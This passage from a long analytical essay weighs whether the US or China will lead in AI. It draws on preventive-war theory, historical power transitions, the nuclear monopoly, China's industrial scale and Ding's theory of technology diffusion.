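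A harder problem for the argument is that racing can reverse the two countries' positions. If AI brings as much power as Aschenbrenner expects, the United States becomes the rising state as it pulls ahead, and China faces the closing window. Washington then has to convince Beijing that it will not abuse its new power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a promise is especially hard to make credible, because nobody could punish a country for breaking it once that country had a decisive strategic advantage.

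Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways to make such a promise believable. They see two main obstacles. First, the penalties that restrain the United States today, such as damage to its reputation, may look trivial beside what it could gain with superintelligence. Second, even if China trusts the present American government, a later one may want different things, or the same officials may change their minds once they have that much power. They are more hopeful if China is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would use one to destroy it. Washington would then only have to reduce China's fear enough to make a preventive war look too risky.

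The danger may be limited in practice. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms, though they think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Long competition also has risks. Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state finds that deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An expensive AI race with no clear end could add to that cost.

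### What the historical cases show

The most quoted figure about power transitions is Graham Allison's count that 12 of 16 ended in war. Allison, of Harvard, named the danger "Thucydides's Trap" after the ancient historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists the 16 cases, drawn from 500 years, in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The four peaceful cases were Spain's challenge to Portugal, America's to Britain, the Soviet Union's to the United States, and Germany's to Britain and France since the 1990s. Popular accounts sometimes go further than Allison. INSEAD Knowledge's *The AI Race Through a Geopolitical Lens*, for instance, opens by saying that a meeting of rising and ruling powers "inevitably leads to conflict", and then asks whether AI is part of the pattern.

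Allison's rate of 12 wars in 16 cases depends on which cases one includes. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania criticizes Allison's list for unclear definitions, missing variables and selection bias, and notes that Allison concedes the set of cases is small. Graduate students and faculty at NYU found that Allison's project never formally defined "ruling power" or "rising power" and relied heavily on one reference history. They repeated the exercise and found 21 cases. After they set aside three that they thought were really about dynasties or religion, 12 of the remaining 18 had ended in war, a rate of about 67 percent compared with Allison's 75 percent. They also noted that the two most recent cases on each list did not lead to direct war, but two cases are too few to prove that nuclear weapons or trade have ended the danger.

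Even if the rate of war were reliable, it would not show that acting early works. In one of the case file's examples, France, then the leading land power in western Europe, went to war in 1521 to reverse the rise of the Hapsburgs. About forty years of intermittent fighting followed, and the Hapsburgs emerged dominant for a century. Measures short of war could also backfire. In the 1620s the Hapsburg general Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet, mainly to defend against Sweden. The Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, took it as an attempt to contain his country and invaded Germany in 1630.

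Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied declining states instead of famous rivalries, and found a much calmer record. Their *Graceful Decline* (2011) compared 18 cases of sharp relative decline among great powers since 1870. The declining states often retrenched, cutting their commitments to match their resources. They shifted burdens to allies, held down military budgets and avoided disputes. MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, covers 16 cases, and according to Defense One (2018) it finds that most states retrenched promptly and in proportion to their decline. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) quotes the book as finding that only two kept their existing policies. Parent has called decline "one of the biggest causes of peace", in Notre Dame Research's *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*.

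Two other scholars challenged the 2011 article's findings in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). Many of the declining states in the article were middle-ranking great powers falling behind one of several others, not leaders about to lose first place to a single rival. Retrenchment may be harder for the United States, whose allies in Asia depend on it for protection against China. Still, the cases are strong evidence against the idea that a declining power must either fight or accept ruin.

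### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a lead in superintelligence is probably the four years in which only the United States had nuclear weapons. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American leaders knew the monopoly would end, though many expected it to last longer. If a closing window justifies decisive action, it would have justified it then.

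The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into control over its rival. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and began a blockade of West Berlin that June. Washington supplied the city by air and did not use the bomb. In 1946 it had offered to give up its nuclear weapons under international control, but it wanted inspections in place first, while Moscow wanted the Americans to disarm first. Neither trusted the other to keep its side of the bargain later, much as one would expect from Fearon's theory.

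Practical limits explain part of this restraint. The United States had only around 50 bombs in mid-1948, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. But Presidents Truman and Eisenhower also decided against preventive war, despite support for it among American officials and officers. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that this support was greater in the years after 1948 than the public rejection of preventive war suggests.

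The nuclear monopoly did bring benefits. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* says the bomb gave the United States unparalleled international influence, but that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

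Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would be different, since it might quickly design and build everything else its owner needed to win. The precedent cannot rule that out, but it does show that a country with a new weapon may also need enough copies of it, ways to deliver them, protection for its allies, and leaders willing to use the weapon. It also shows that people can be wrong about which side will grow stronger over time. Some Americans in the early 1950s thought their country had to act before the Soviet Union grew too strong, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

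### If China is already near its peak

The case for acting early assumes that China will be relatively stronger later. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think this is probably wrong. In their book *Danger Zone*, they describe China as a peaking power, one that has risen fast but now faces slower growth, an aging population and increasingly hostile neighbors. They think the 2020s are dangerous because China's window is closing. Germany before the First World War and Japan before Pearl Harbor had also risen quickly, and both gambled on war when their prospects worsened.

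By their argument, China has the preventive motive and the United States has a reason to be patient. In the worked example, a state with only a 0.2 chance of winning gains nothing by fighting early, however far that chance will fall, if its rival concedes enough for now. But China might do better in a war over Taiwan, which is close to its coast. If China had a 0.6 chance of winning and war would cost it 1, it would fight if it expected that chance to fall by more than about 0.056. A smaller expected fall would be enough if Washington conceded less than the whole prize in the meantime, and over Taiwan Washington surely would concede less. A nuclear-scale cost would again make war a bad choice, though leaders who expect a short, limited war may not expect that cost.

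The evidence on AI is mixed. China has far more industry in which to use AI than the United States does, and robots could partly make up for its shrinking workforce, so AI might postpone its peak. But the American advantage in chips still seems to be growing, judging by the forecast for Huawei and Nvidia that Anthropic cites. A window can therefore open in one kind of power while it closes in another. Beijing's expectations also matter as much as the true trend, since a government that wrongly believes it is declining has the same motive to gamble as one that is.

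If China is still rising, the case for slowing it down and settling disputes early is stronger. If it is peaking, Washington should make an attack on Taiwan look hopeless in the next few years while leaving China with prospects good enough to make waiting worthwhile. Broad technology restrictions could then do harm by making those prospects look worse, though narrower ones on military technology might still help. Rushing for decisive superiority would be even riskier, because it would speed up the decline that Beijing feared.

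Both forecasts support a stronger defense of Taiwan, so Washington can begin there without knowing which is right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach to AI. They want the United States to become more resilient, prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than race to AGI or try to slow progress toward it.

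## The case that China's scale will carry it to first place

Whether China is still rising depends partly on how much its size helps it. It has about four times as many people as the United States, uses more than twice as much electricity and makes far more goods. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) describes a country betting on scale, speed and real-world adoption while Americans pursue breakthroughs. If that bet succeeds, the United States could come second even if its companies keep making slightly better models, because China would use AI more cheaply and in more places.

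In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the technology writer Dan Wang urges the United States to build more power plants and revive its manufacturing, because otherwise China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck". On this view, China's advantages may matter little until it can get enough chips.

### Electricity

Data centers need a great deal of power, and a company cannot use its chips without a grid connection. China consumed about 10,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States generated roughly 4,400. China also added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, Asia Times reports, about ten times what the US Energy Information Administration counted for the United States.

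Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time, so a tenfold lead in capacity means a smaller lead in electricity generated. That lead is still large compared with what AI needs. Asia Times cites a projection that American data centers will use about 9 percent of US electricity by 2030, which would be around 400 terawatt-hours. China's total consumption grew by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025 alone.

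Cheap, plentiful electricity lets China compensate for less efficient chips by running more of them, but China is still short of chips. American companies can afford to work around a slow grid, for example by installing gas turbines beside their data centers, because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center and chips are the largest. China's electricity supply would become decisive if the country got plenty of chips while finished American data centers were still waiting for a grid connection.

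### Factories and robots

Manufacturing matters for AI because factories are customers for it, and the machines in them produce data that can train robots. A robot maker with its parts suppliers nearby can also redesign a product in weeks. If AI starts designing new weapons or power equipment, factories will still be needed to build them.

China accounted for about 28 percent of the world's manufacturing output in 2024 and the United States for about 17 percent, according to the World Bank. The UN's industrial development agency has projected that China's share could reach 45 percent by 2030. China's lead is bigger in robots. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

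Much of this difference comes from China having more factory workers. The federation found that in 2023 China had 470 robots for every 10,000 factory workers and the United States had 295, so American factories are less automated than Chinese ones, but the gap is much smaller than ninefold. Most of these robots also repeat a fixed routine and use little AI.

Chinese planners are betting on what they call embodied AI, which controls robots and vehicles. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, open their study of it at a Zeekr electric car factory, where a team of humanoid robots lifted boxes and assembled parts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how this could build on itself, as Chinese labs release their models openly, industrial firms adapt them, and that use helps improve the next models.

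The technology is still immature. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that robotic systems for handling objects succeeded 89.4 percent of the time in simulation but in only 12 percent of real household tasks. *Physical AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, says that the mature software, hardware and data such robots would need do not yet exist at scale. Factories are much more orderly than homes, so industrial robots may improve sooner. China is well placed if they do, but nobody has yet shown that a lead in factory robots turns into a lead in AI generally.

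### Engineers and researchers

A larger population produces more engineers, who can try more ideas and adapt AI to more industries. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists China's "deep bench" of AI engineering talent among its main strengths, but puts the United States ahead in frontier models and compute. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers who wrote leading AI papers in 2022 and found that 47 percent of the top fifth had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. But many had moved to the United States, where 42 percent of the top fifth worked, compared with 28 percent in China.

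The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the latest year alone, according to Stanford figures cited by Fortune (2026). The United States still has more AI researchers than any other country in those figures, and more still arrive than leave. Fortune also cites a Hoover Institution study which found that DeepSeek had built its team largely from people trained in China, so Chinese labs no longer depend on attracting researchers back from abroad.

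The number of researchers may matter less in the future. As AI does more AI research, a lab's output depends more on how much computing power it can give its models and less on how many people it employs. That would favor the United States as long as it has more chips. Putting AI into hospitals, ports and machine tools, however, will probably require human engineers for longer.

### What a survey of 1,181 firms really counted

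In September 2026 China's state broadcaster CGTN published *61% vs. 26%*, an opinion piece by Tian (2026) whose headline calls this comparison "the number behind the real US-China AI divide". The figures almost certainly come from a report that the American research organization RAND published that August. They are not adoption rates in that report, though a reader could easily take them that way.

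RAND researchers built a dataset of companies that develop AI, according to Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026). Despite the title, they did not survey companies about whether they use AI. According to 虎嗅网's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, they gathered every company they could find that had hired machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared on model leaderboards. They then narrowed these 26,629 candidates to 1,181 developers in China and the United States.

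The 61 percent is the American figure. It is the share of American developers in the dataset that sell pure software, and the Chinese share is 26 percent, according to 虎嗅网's *美智库* (2026). The other Chinese developers more often make or run physical things:

| Share of AI developers working on | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30% | 15% |
| Transport | 26% | 15% |
| Humanoid robots | 12% | 2% |
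| Health care | 17% | 28% |
| Scientific research | 5% | 10% |

The underlying technology is much the same in both countries. About a fifth of the developers in each build foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. More than half of the Chinese developers belong to larger companies whose main business is something else, such as power grids or cars, which supports the claim that Chinese AI is closer to industry. But the percentages count companies, so a small robotics firm counts as much as OpenAI, and they don't measure how well the products work or how many customers have bought them.

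### Which country uses AI more

A country gains from AI when its companies and workers use it well, but sources disagree on whether China or the United States is ahead in using it. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026), citing the accounting firm KPMG, reports that China leads the world in using AI agents. Microsoft's estimates, given earlier, put the United States well ahead of China in the share of people using AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that such estimates differ because researchers ask different people different questions, and compares McKinsey's survey with payment records from the finance company Ramp and a US Census Bureau survey. Of these, only the Census survey is designed to represent all businesses in a country, as Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* explains.

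| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| KPMG, 2026 | Surveyed companies with AI agents in their technology departments | 81% | 69% (global sample) |
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | All businesses that use AI | No equivalent | 17–20% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses in its sample that pay for AI | No equivalent | 55.9% |

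Estimates of American AI adoption range from a fifth to more than half, depending on the method. The 81 percent from a survey of Chinese companies isn't comparable with the Census Bureau's 20 percent, because large companies adopt AI sooner and dominate many business surveys. Xinhua also reports a survey, run with the help of a recruitment website, in which 97.5 percent of Chinese professionals used AI at least weekly. That result is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 15.4 percent unless the two figures cover very different groups of people.

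Microsoft's percentages imply that China, with its larger population, has about 150 million AI users and the United States 58 million, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The total matters to a company that wants customers or data. The share of people using AI matters more for national productivity, and China's share is lower on the only measure that covers both populations.

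Chinese people are also more open to AI. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 54 percent of Chinese respondents embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent of Americans. That could make it easier to introduce AI into China's schools and hospitals.

Using AI doesn't guarantee a benefit. Almost half of the 205 executives Deloitte surveyed in China said returns on AI were below expectations (Yicai Global, *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, 2026). Accenture found that more Chinese companies were adopting AI fully but that most saw no financial return (Yicai Global, *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*, 2026). Companies elsewhere have similar trouble. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), only 37 percent of companies said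 AI had any effect on their operating profit.

### What the party-state can direct

The Chinese government can use bank loans, land, state-owned companies and local officials' careers to pursue one goal. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Beijing is trying to build up every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and that it aims to improve many industries and services rather than to reach AGI. Beijing's "AI Plus" program pushes AI into one sector after another.

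This kind of support has worked before. After more than a decade of subsidies, China makes over 70 percent of the world's electric cars and accounts for over 80 percent of output at every main stage of solar panel manufacturing, according to the International Energy Agency. In both industries, Beijing created demand as well as supply and let many companies compete.

It was also expensive. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, a Washington research center, put government support for electric cars at about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. Too many companies built too many factories, and China's biggest solar manufacturers shed nearly a third of their workers in 2024 as prices collapsed. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) estimated that industrial policy costs the country about 4 percent of GDP a year and lowers productivity by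 about 1.2 percent by sending resources to the wrong places. A government that mainly wants to lead an industry may accept that cost, but money spent on surplus solar factories was not available for chips.

The same state power can hurt the companies it is meant to help. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a finance company tied to the internet company Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The next spring they fined Alibaba, now one of China's leading AI developers, $2.8 billion, and then they banned most for-profit tutoring. By the time the campaign eased in 2022, Chinese technology companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Defenders say the crackdown moved talent from shopping apps into harder technology, which may be partly true, but investors also learned how quickly the rules could change.

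Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to the unofficial tracker *US vs China*, which cites Stanford's AI Index. The Chinese figure understates the country's total investment, according to the tracker. State-backed funds have put about $184 billion into AI since 2000, and Beijing announced another fund of $138 billion in 2025. Together, these Chinese sums are spread over decades and only slightly exceed one year of private American investment.

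RAND's *Will China's Industrial Policy Help It Win the AI Race?* (2025) concludes that state support will probably speed up China's progress despite some waste and conflicting priorities. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* is more skeptical, because the state can pay for data centers but cannot make customers pay for the services that run on them. InnoLight, one of China's best AI suppliers, makes optical parts for data centers and was growing mostly because of spending abroad. In the first half of 2026, its overseas sales rose 209.9 percent, while its sales in mainland China rose only 7.7 percent.

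State direction probably works best when engineers already know roughly what to build and need to build a lot of it cheaply. That is true of solar panels and power lines, and perhaps of robots in a few years. It is less true of frontier AI research, since no ministry knows which idea will work next. But China may not need to find that idea first if its companies can copy it within months.

### What the United States could copy

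Some of these advantages come from size and would be very hard to match. The United States will not have a billion more people, and it could take decades to build supplier networks as dense as those around cities such as Shenzhen. The United States could reduce other advantages by making different choices. Congress and the states could shorten the years that American projects wait for permits, power lines and grid connections. A change in visa policy could bring back foreign researchers even sooner. American factories could also buy more robots, although many of those robots would depend on Chinese parts.

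The United States has already copied some of China's state direction. It subsidized chip factories under a 2022 law and took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. But the government cannot move a town to make room for a factory or order banks to lend, and the courts would stop it from treating a company as Beijing treated Ant. Much of what the United States could usefully copy therefore involves removing its own obstacles, which may be most of what it needs to do on electricity and talent.

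### How much of China's size is left over

Beckley's formula, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, is based on a distinction between gross and net power. Gross power is everything a country has, while net power is what remains after it has fed, policed and cared for its people and covered the cost of inefficient production. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he found that net measures predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes better than gross measures did over 200 years. Nineteenth-century China had a huge economy but repeatedly lost to smaller, richer countries because most of its output went to keeping its people alive.

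By that formula, China had about 10 percent of America's power in 2024 if its GDP is converted at market exchange rates, and about 40 percent if it is adjusted for China's lower prices. That range is wide, and multiplying by GDP per person is a rough way to subtract costs. For AI, one can often measure the surplus directly. The relevant surplus for data centers is the electricity left over after homes and factories have used theirs. China does well on that measure but badly on advanced chips.

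China's population fell for a fourth year in 2025, when there were 7.9 million births and 11.3 million deaths, and in the UN's central projection it loses about 200 million people by 2054. The government will have to support many more pensioners while the workforce shrinks. But the decline is slow compared with the pace of AI development, and China will still have over 1.3 billion people in 2030.

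Debt and weak spending could hurt China sooner. China's government, companies and households together owe nearly three times the country's GDP, compared with about two and a half times in the United States. The two countries differ more in who owes the money than in how much. Many Chinese local governments, which pay for much of the country's industrial policy, borrowed against land whose value has since fallen. Chinese households spend only about 40 percent of GDP, compared with almost 70 percent in the United States, so factories have to sell abroad what people at home don't buy. China's AI companies also have too few paying customers and compete by cutting prices.

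All this slows the economic growth that the argument from scale depends on. Bloomberg Economics expects China to grow by about 3.6 percent a year over the next decade, according to InternetUA's *Китай може обійти США в розвитку штучного інтелекту до 2030 року* (2026). China's economy is now a little under two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates. If China grew at 3.6 percent a year and the United States at 2 percent, with exchange rates and relative prices unchanged, China would need nearly thirty years to catch up.

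### Allied scale

Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, think Americans put too much weight on these weaknesses. In *Underestimating China* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, they argue that China now exceeds the United States in scale, roughly as the United States exceeded Britain a century ago, and that the United States cannot match it alone. They propose "allied scale", in which the United States and its partners would pool their markets, technology and industry.

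By one count, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand have a combined economy of $60 trillion, against China's $18 trillion. They make about half of the world's manufactured goods, while China makes about a third, and they spend roughly twice as much as China on defense. Without India, which is not a US treaty ally, the group would have fewer people than China.

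Adding up these economies assumes that the countries will act together. Campbell and Doshi want shared tariffs against Chinese goods and lower barriers among the partners. The United States instead raised tariffs on nearly all of them in 2025, settling on about 15 percent for Japan, South Korea and the European Union. India faced 50 percent for several months. In January 2026 President Trump threatened several European countries with further tariffs over Greenland before backing down, and Canada agreed to let in some Chinese electric cars at a low tariff. The alliances survived, and cooperation on AI grew. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group including Japan and South Korea, to secure supply chains for chips and AI, though it covers only part of the industrial base that Campbell and Doshi had in mind.

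*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) looked for pairs of countries that wrote more AI papers together than their overall output would predict. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but the trend since 2000 was less favorable to Washington. Britain and Germany had moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Poland had moved closer to China and away from the United States. Japan, Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Israel had moved closer to both. Writing papers together is a weak sign of political loyalty, as Taiwan's shift toward China shows, and the collaboration data stop before the export controls of 2022.

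### Bloomberg's forecast for 2030

On October 28, 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, forecast that China would lead the world in 8 of 17 key industries by the end of 2030, including large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its analysts, led by Francis Chan, expect American models to keep a slight edge at the frontier and China to do best in low-cost AI because it is skilled at making software efficient. They expect the two countries to lead in AI together, with neither likely to dominate. 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026) reported the forecast under a headline saying that Chinese AI models would lead the world, a less cautious claim than the forecast makes.

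The analysts also expect China to lead in making biological medicines and in all three clean-energy fields they cover, including electric cars and energy storage. They say it already leads in producing humanoid robots and in parts of shipbuilding. Chinese companies mostly lag in chips and optical networking today, and the analysts expect them only to become competitive, as 上游新闻's *中国在多个关键行业有望全球领先* (2026) also reports. InternetUA, working from other news reports, wrongly lists both fields among those where China will lead.

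So China can "lead" in language models on this forecast without making the best ones, presumably by supplying cheap models that more people use. Counting 8 fields out of 17 also gives shipbuilding and language models equal weight. Bloomberg Intelligence writes for investors, who care about market share, but it warns them that it expects China's AI companies to wait for profits until their price war ends, according to 凤凰网's *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026). The forecast supports the claim that scale will make China a leading industrial power in AI, but it does not predict that China will come first overall.

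## The case that neither country will dominate

Bloomberg's analysts expect the United States and China to lead in AI together, and some American strategists agree because they think AI covers too many different things for one country to win at all of them. Others predict a multipolar AI world in which Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states matter as well. These claims are separate, because two countries can keep each other from dominating while everyone else depends on one or both of them.

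### Two leaders in different things

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the most likely outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would continue to have the best models and sell the most advanced AI services. Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

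Kahl accepts that the United States leads at the frontier and has far more computing power. But he thinks the best Chinese models are already nearly as good for many everyday jobs, such as translating documents, writing routine code or answering customers. A company that only wants a customer service chatbot has little reason to pay for the best model.

Kahl thinks American policy has made this split more likely. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. The administration hoped to earn money for American companies and keep American standards in use without risking America's lead. Kahl fears that the chips will instead help Chinese companies win the markets where customers need only "good enough" AI.

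The two countries can have different strengths within a single product. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, suggests in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that American robots may be smarter and safer while Chinese robots are stronger and more durable, because China makes better batteries and moving parts. He also worries that China will soon overtake the United States in robot software, which would end this division of strengths, at least in robotics.

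Kahl had earlier worked with Jim Mitre of RAND on a list of five separate AI races. Kahl and Mitre see a different balance in each:

| Race | Where the two countries stand |
|---|---|
| Inventing better AI, up to AGI | United States narrowly ahead |
| Using AI in defense and intelligence | China better placed to turn civilian technology into military strength |
| Using AI across the economy | United States ahead in software, China in physical industry |
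| Supplying the world's AI infrastructure | United States focused on rich partners, China moving into poorer countries |
| The "race to the bottom" on safety | Both tempted to cut corners |

Kahl and Mitre meant this as a warning to Washington, and it could hold even if China won most of the races that can be won. Kahl's forecast of two lasting leaders also assumes that a large lead in one area will not bring a lead in the others. Aschenbrenner would reject that assumption because he expects superintelligence to design the robots, weapons and factories too.

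### Whether there is a finish line

Wang (2025), in *2025 letter*, answers arguments like Aschenbrenner's. He believes in AI's potential but doubts that it will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese labs are behind, he writes, "but not by years", so if an American lab reached superintelligence, they would probably follow soon after. Unless the advantage were immediately decisive, the United States might lose its monopoly on superintelligence, as it did on the atomic bomb. Wang prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes getting companies and workers to use the technology.

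Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute thinks the history of the atomic bomb supports both sides of the debate over whether AI is a race. Being first to build the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but coming second, third or fourth seems to have mattered much less in the Cold War. So the answer depends on whether AI will be an even greater weapon than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

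*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay first published in Foreign Affairs, separates two questions that are often conflated in this debate. One is whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", very good at some tasks and poor at others. The other is how easily a follower can catch up, for instance by stealing a model or training on its answers. The case for two lasting leaders is strongest if AI stays bounded and catching up stays easy. Even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI reaches superintelligence.

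Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks neither country is likely to pull decisively ahead. That would take a breakthrough that the leader could defend, and Chinese labs have kept within months of American ones at a fraction of the cost. Drexel also wrote, in June 2026, that even many optimistic researchers had become more skeptical of a sudden takeoff. Amodei has since warned that AI is speeding up its own development, so this part of Drexel's case is much less convincing now. The argument that Chinese labs can catch up quickly has held up better, though it might also fail in an intelligence explosion.

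### Ding's diffusion theory

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, that being first matters less than people think. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, whereas older accounts focus on "leading sectors", new industries such as cotton textiles or chemicals that one country comes to dominate. General-purpose technologies keep improving for a long time and have uses across most of the economy, but many other changes have to happen before the economy benefits.

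Electricity shows why this takes so long. Factories used to drive all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the factory around the work. They also needed power stations and wiring. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding told Schneider that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society and have their full effect.

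The country that spreads such a technology most widely sustains faster productivity growth than its rivals. Eventually it has the leading economy, and it can turn that wealth into military strength and influence. Ding thinks the winner is usually the country with the broadest base of ordinary engineers who can adapt existing inventions to particular trades, and that having a handful of brilliant inventors matters much less. He calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

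His account of American manufacturing between 1870 and 1914 illustrates the theory. Britain, France and Germany were more advanced scientifically and built very sophisticated machine tools, which are powered machines that cut and shape metal, according to Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). But American companies used machine tools in far more industries. With good machine tools, a factory could make parts so nearly identical that any of them would fit, and workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. The method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods.

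Ding attributes the difference mainly to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, while Germany's many engineers had a theoretical education and weak links to industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states land to fund colleges that taught "the mechanic arts". Ding says the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many set up technical programs. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia trained engineers and brought companies together. The toolmaker William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread there in 1864, so that a bolt from one workshop would fit a nut from another. German industry was slower to agree on such standards. The United States overtook Britain in productivity although others had made many of the scientific advances.

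*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book, mostly praises the theory but finds some gaps. Daniel Drezner objects that it is hard to tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. David Kang doubts Ding's explanation that Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s because a shortage of software engineers slowed the spread of computers. Kang thinks Japan had too few people, whereas China could match the American economy with a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replies that efficiency counts as well as size, and that Japan came closer than China has. At its peak, Japan's economy was 71 percent the size of America's, compared with about 65 percent for China's today.

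Ding thinks the United States is well placed to win the contest to spread AI, though much more slowly than people in Silicon Valley expect, so the theory does not predict a draw. In his 2023 interview with Schneider, he said that about 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China. He also found that China ranked roughly 30 places lower in the world for spreading technology than for inventing it. Kahl and Mitre think China is ahead in industrial AI, but Ding was looking at technologies such as cloud computing and business software, which China has been slow to adopt. He considers high-speed rail and delivery apps misleading examples of how well China spreads technology. Neither his figures nor counts of robots measure how much AI is raising productivity.

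### When AI does the skilled work itself

Ding's theory depends on skilled people being scarce. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in the same roundtable whether AI is different because it replaces workers. If a model can fit new software to a hospital's records, a country might not need thirty years to train enough engineers to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same objection, that past technologies may be a poor guide to one that speeds up its own adoption.

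When Schneider's co-host put a version of this to Ding, he conceded that his forecast of several decades might be "a bit outdated" for software. He suggested measuring the time from 1 percent adoption in an early industry to 50 percent in the median industry. By such measures, he said, diffusion has sped up only slightly since electricity. The US Census Bureau found in 2018 that only about 3 percent of American companies used AI, and its recent surveys found that around a fifth did. The surveys are not identical, but that is quick growth by historical standards. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, which the blog post *China vs. USA* (2026) reproduces, Ding still describes a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

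A lack of skill is only one thing that slows adoption. Companies also need permission from regulators, someone to accept legal liability, and time to reorganize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the cost of AI and the difficulty of connecting it to existing systems. A Danish study cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found minimal economic effects through early 2024. That is weak evidence about today's AI, because models then could do much less work on their own.

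Software engineering better shows how fast diffusion can be. *What will be left for us to work on?*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, uses the field to distinguish a model's abilities from the products built on them. Models became much more useful to programmers once companies turned them into coding agents. Programmers could adopt these agents without a license or a new building and test the results in minutes, but AI can't spread nearly as fast in hospitals and power grids.

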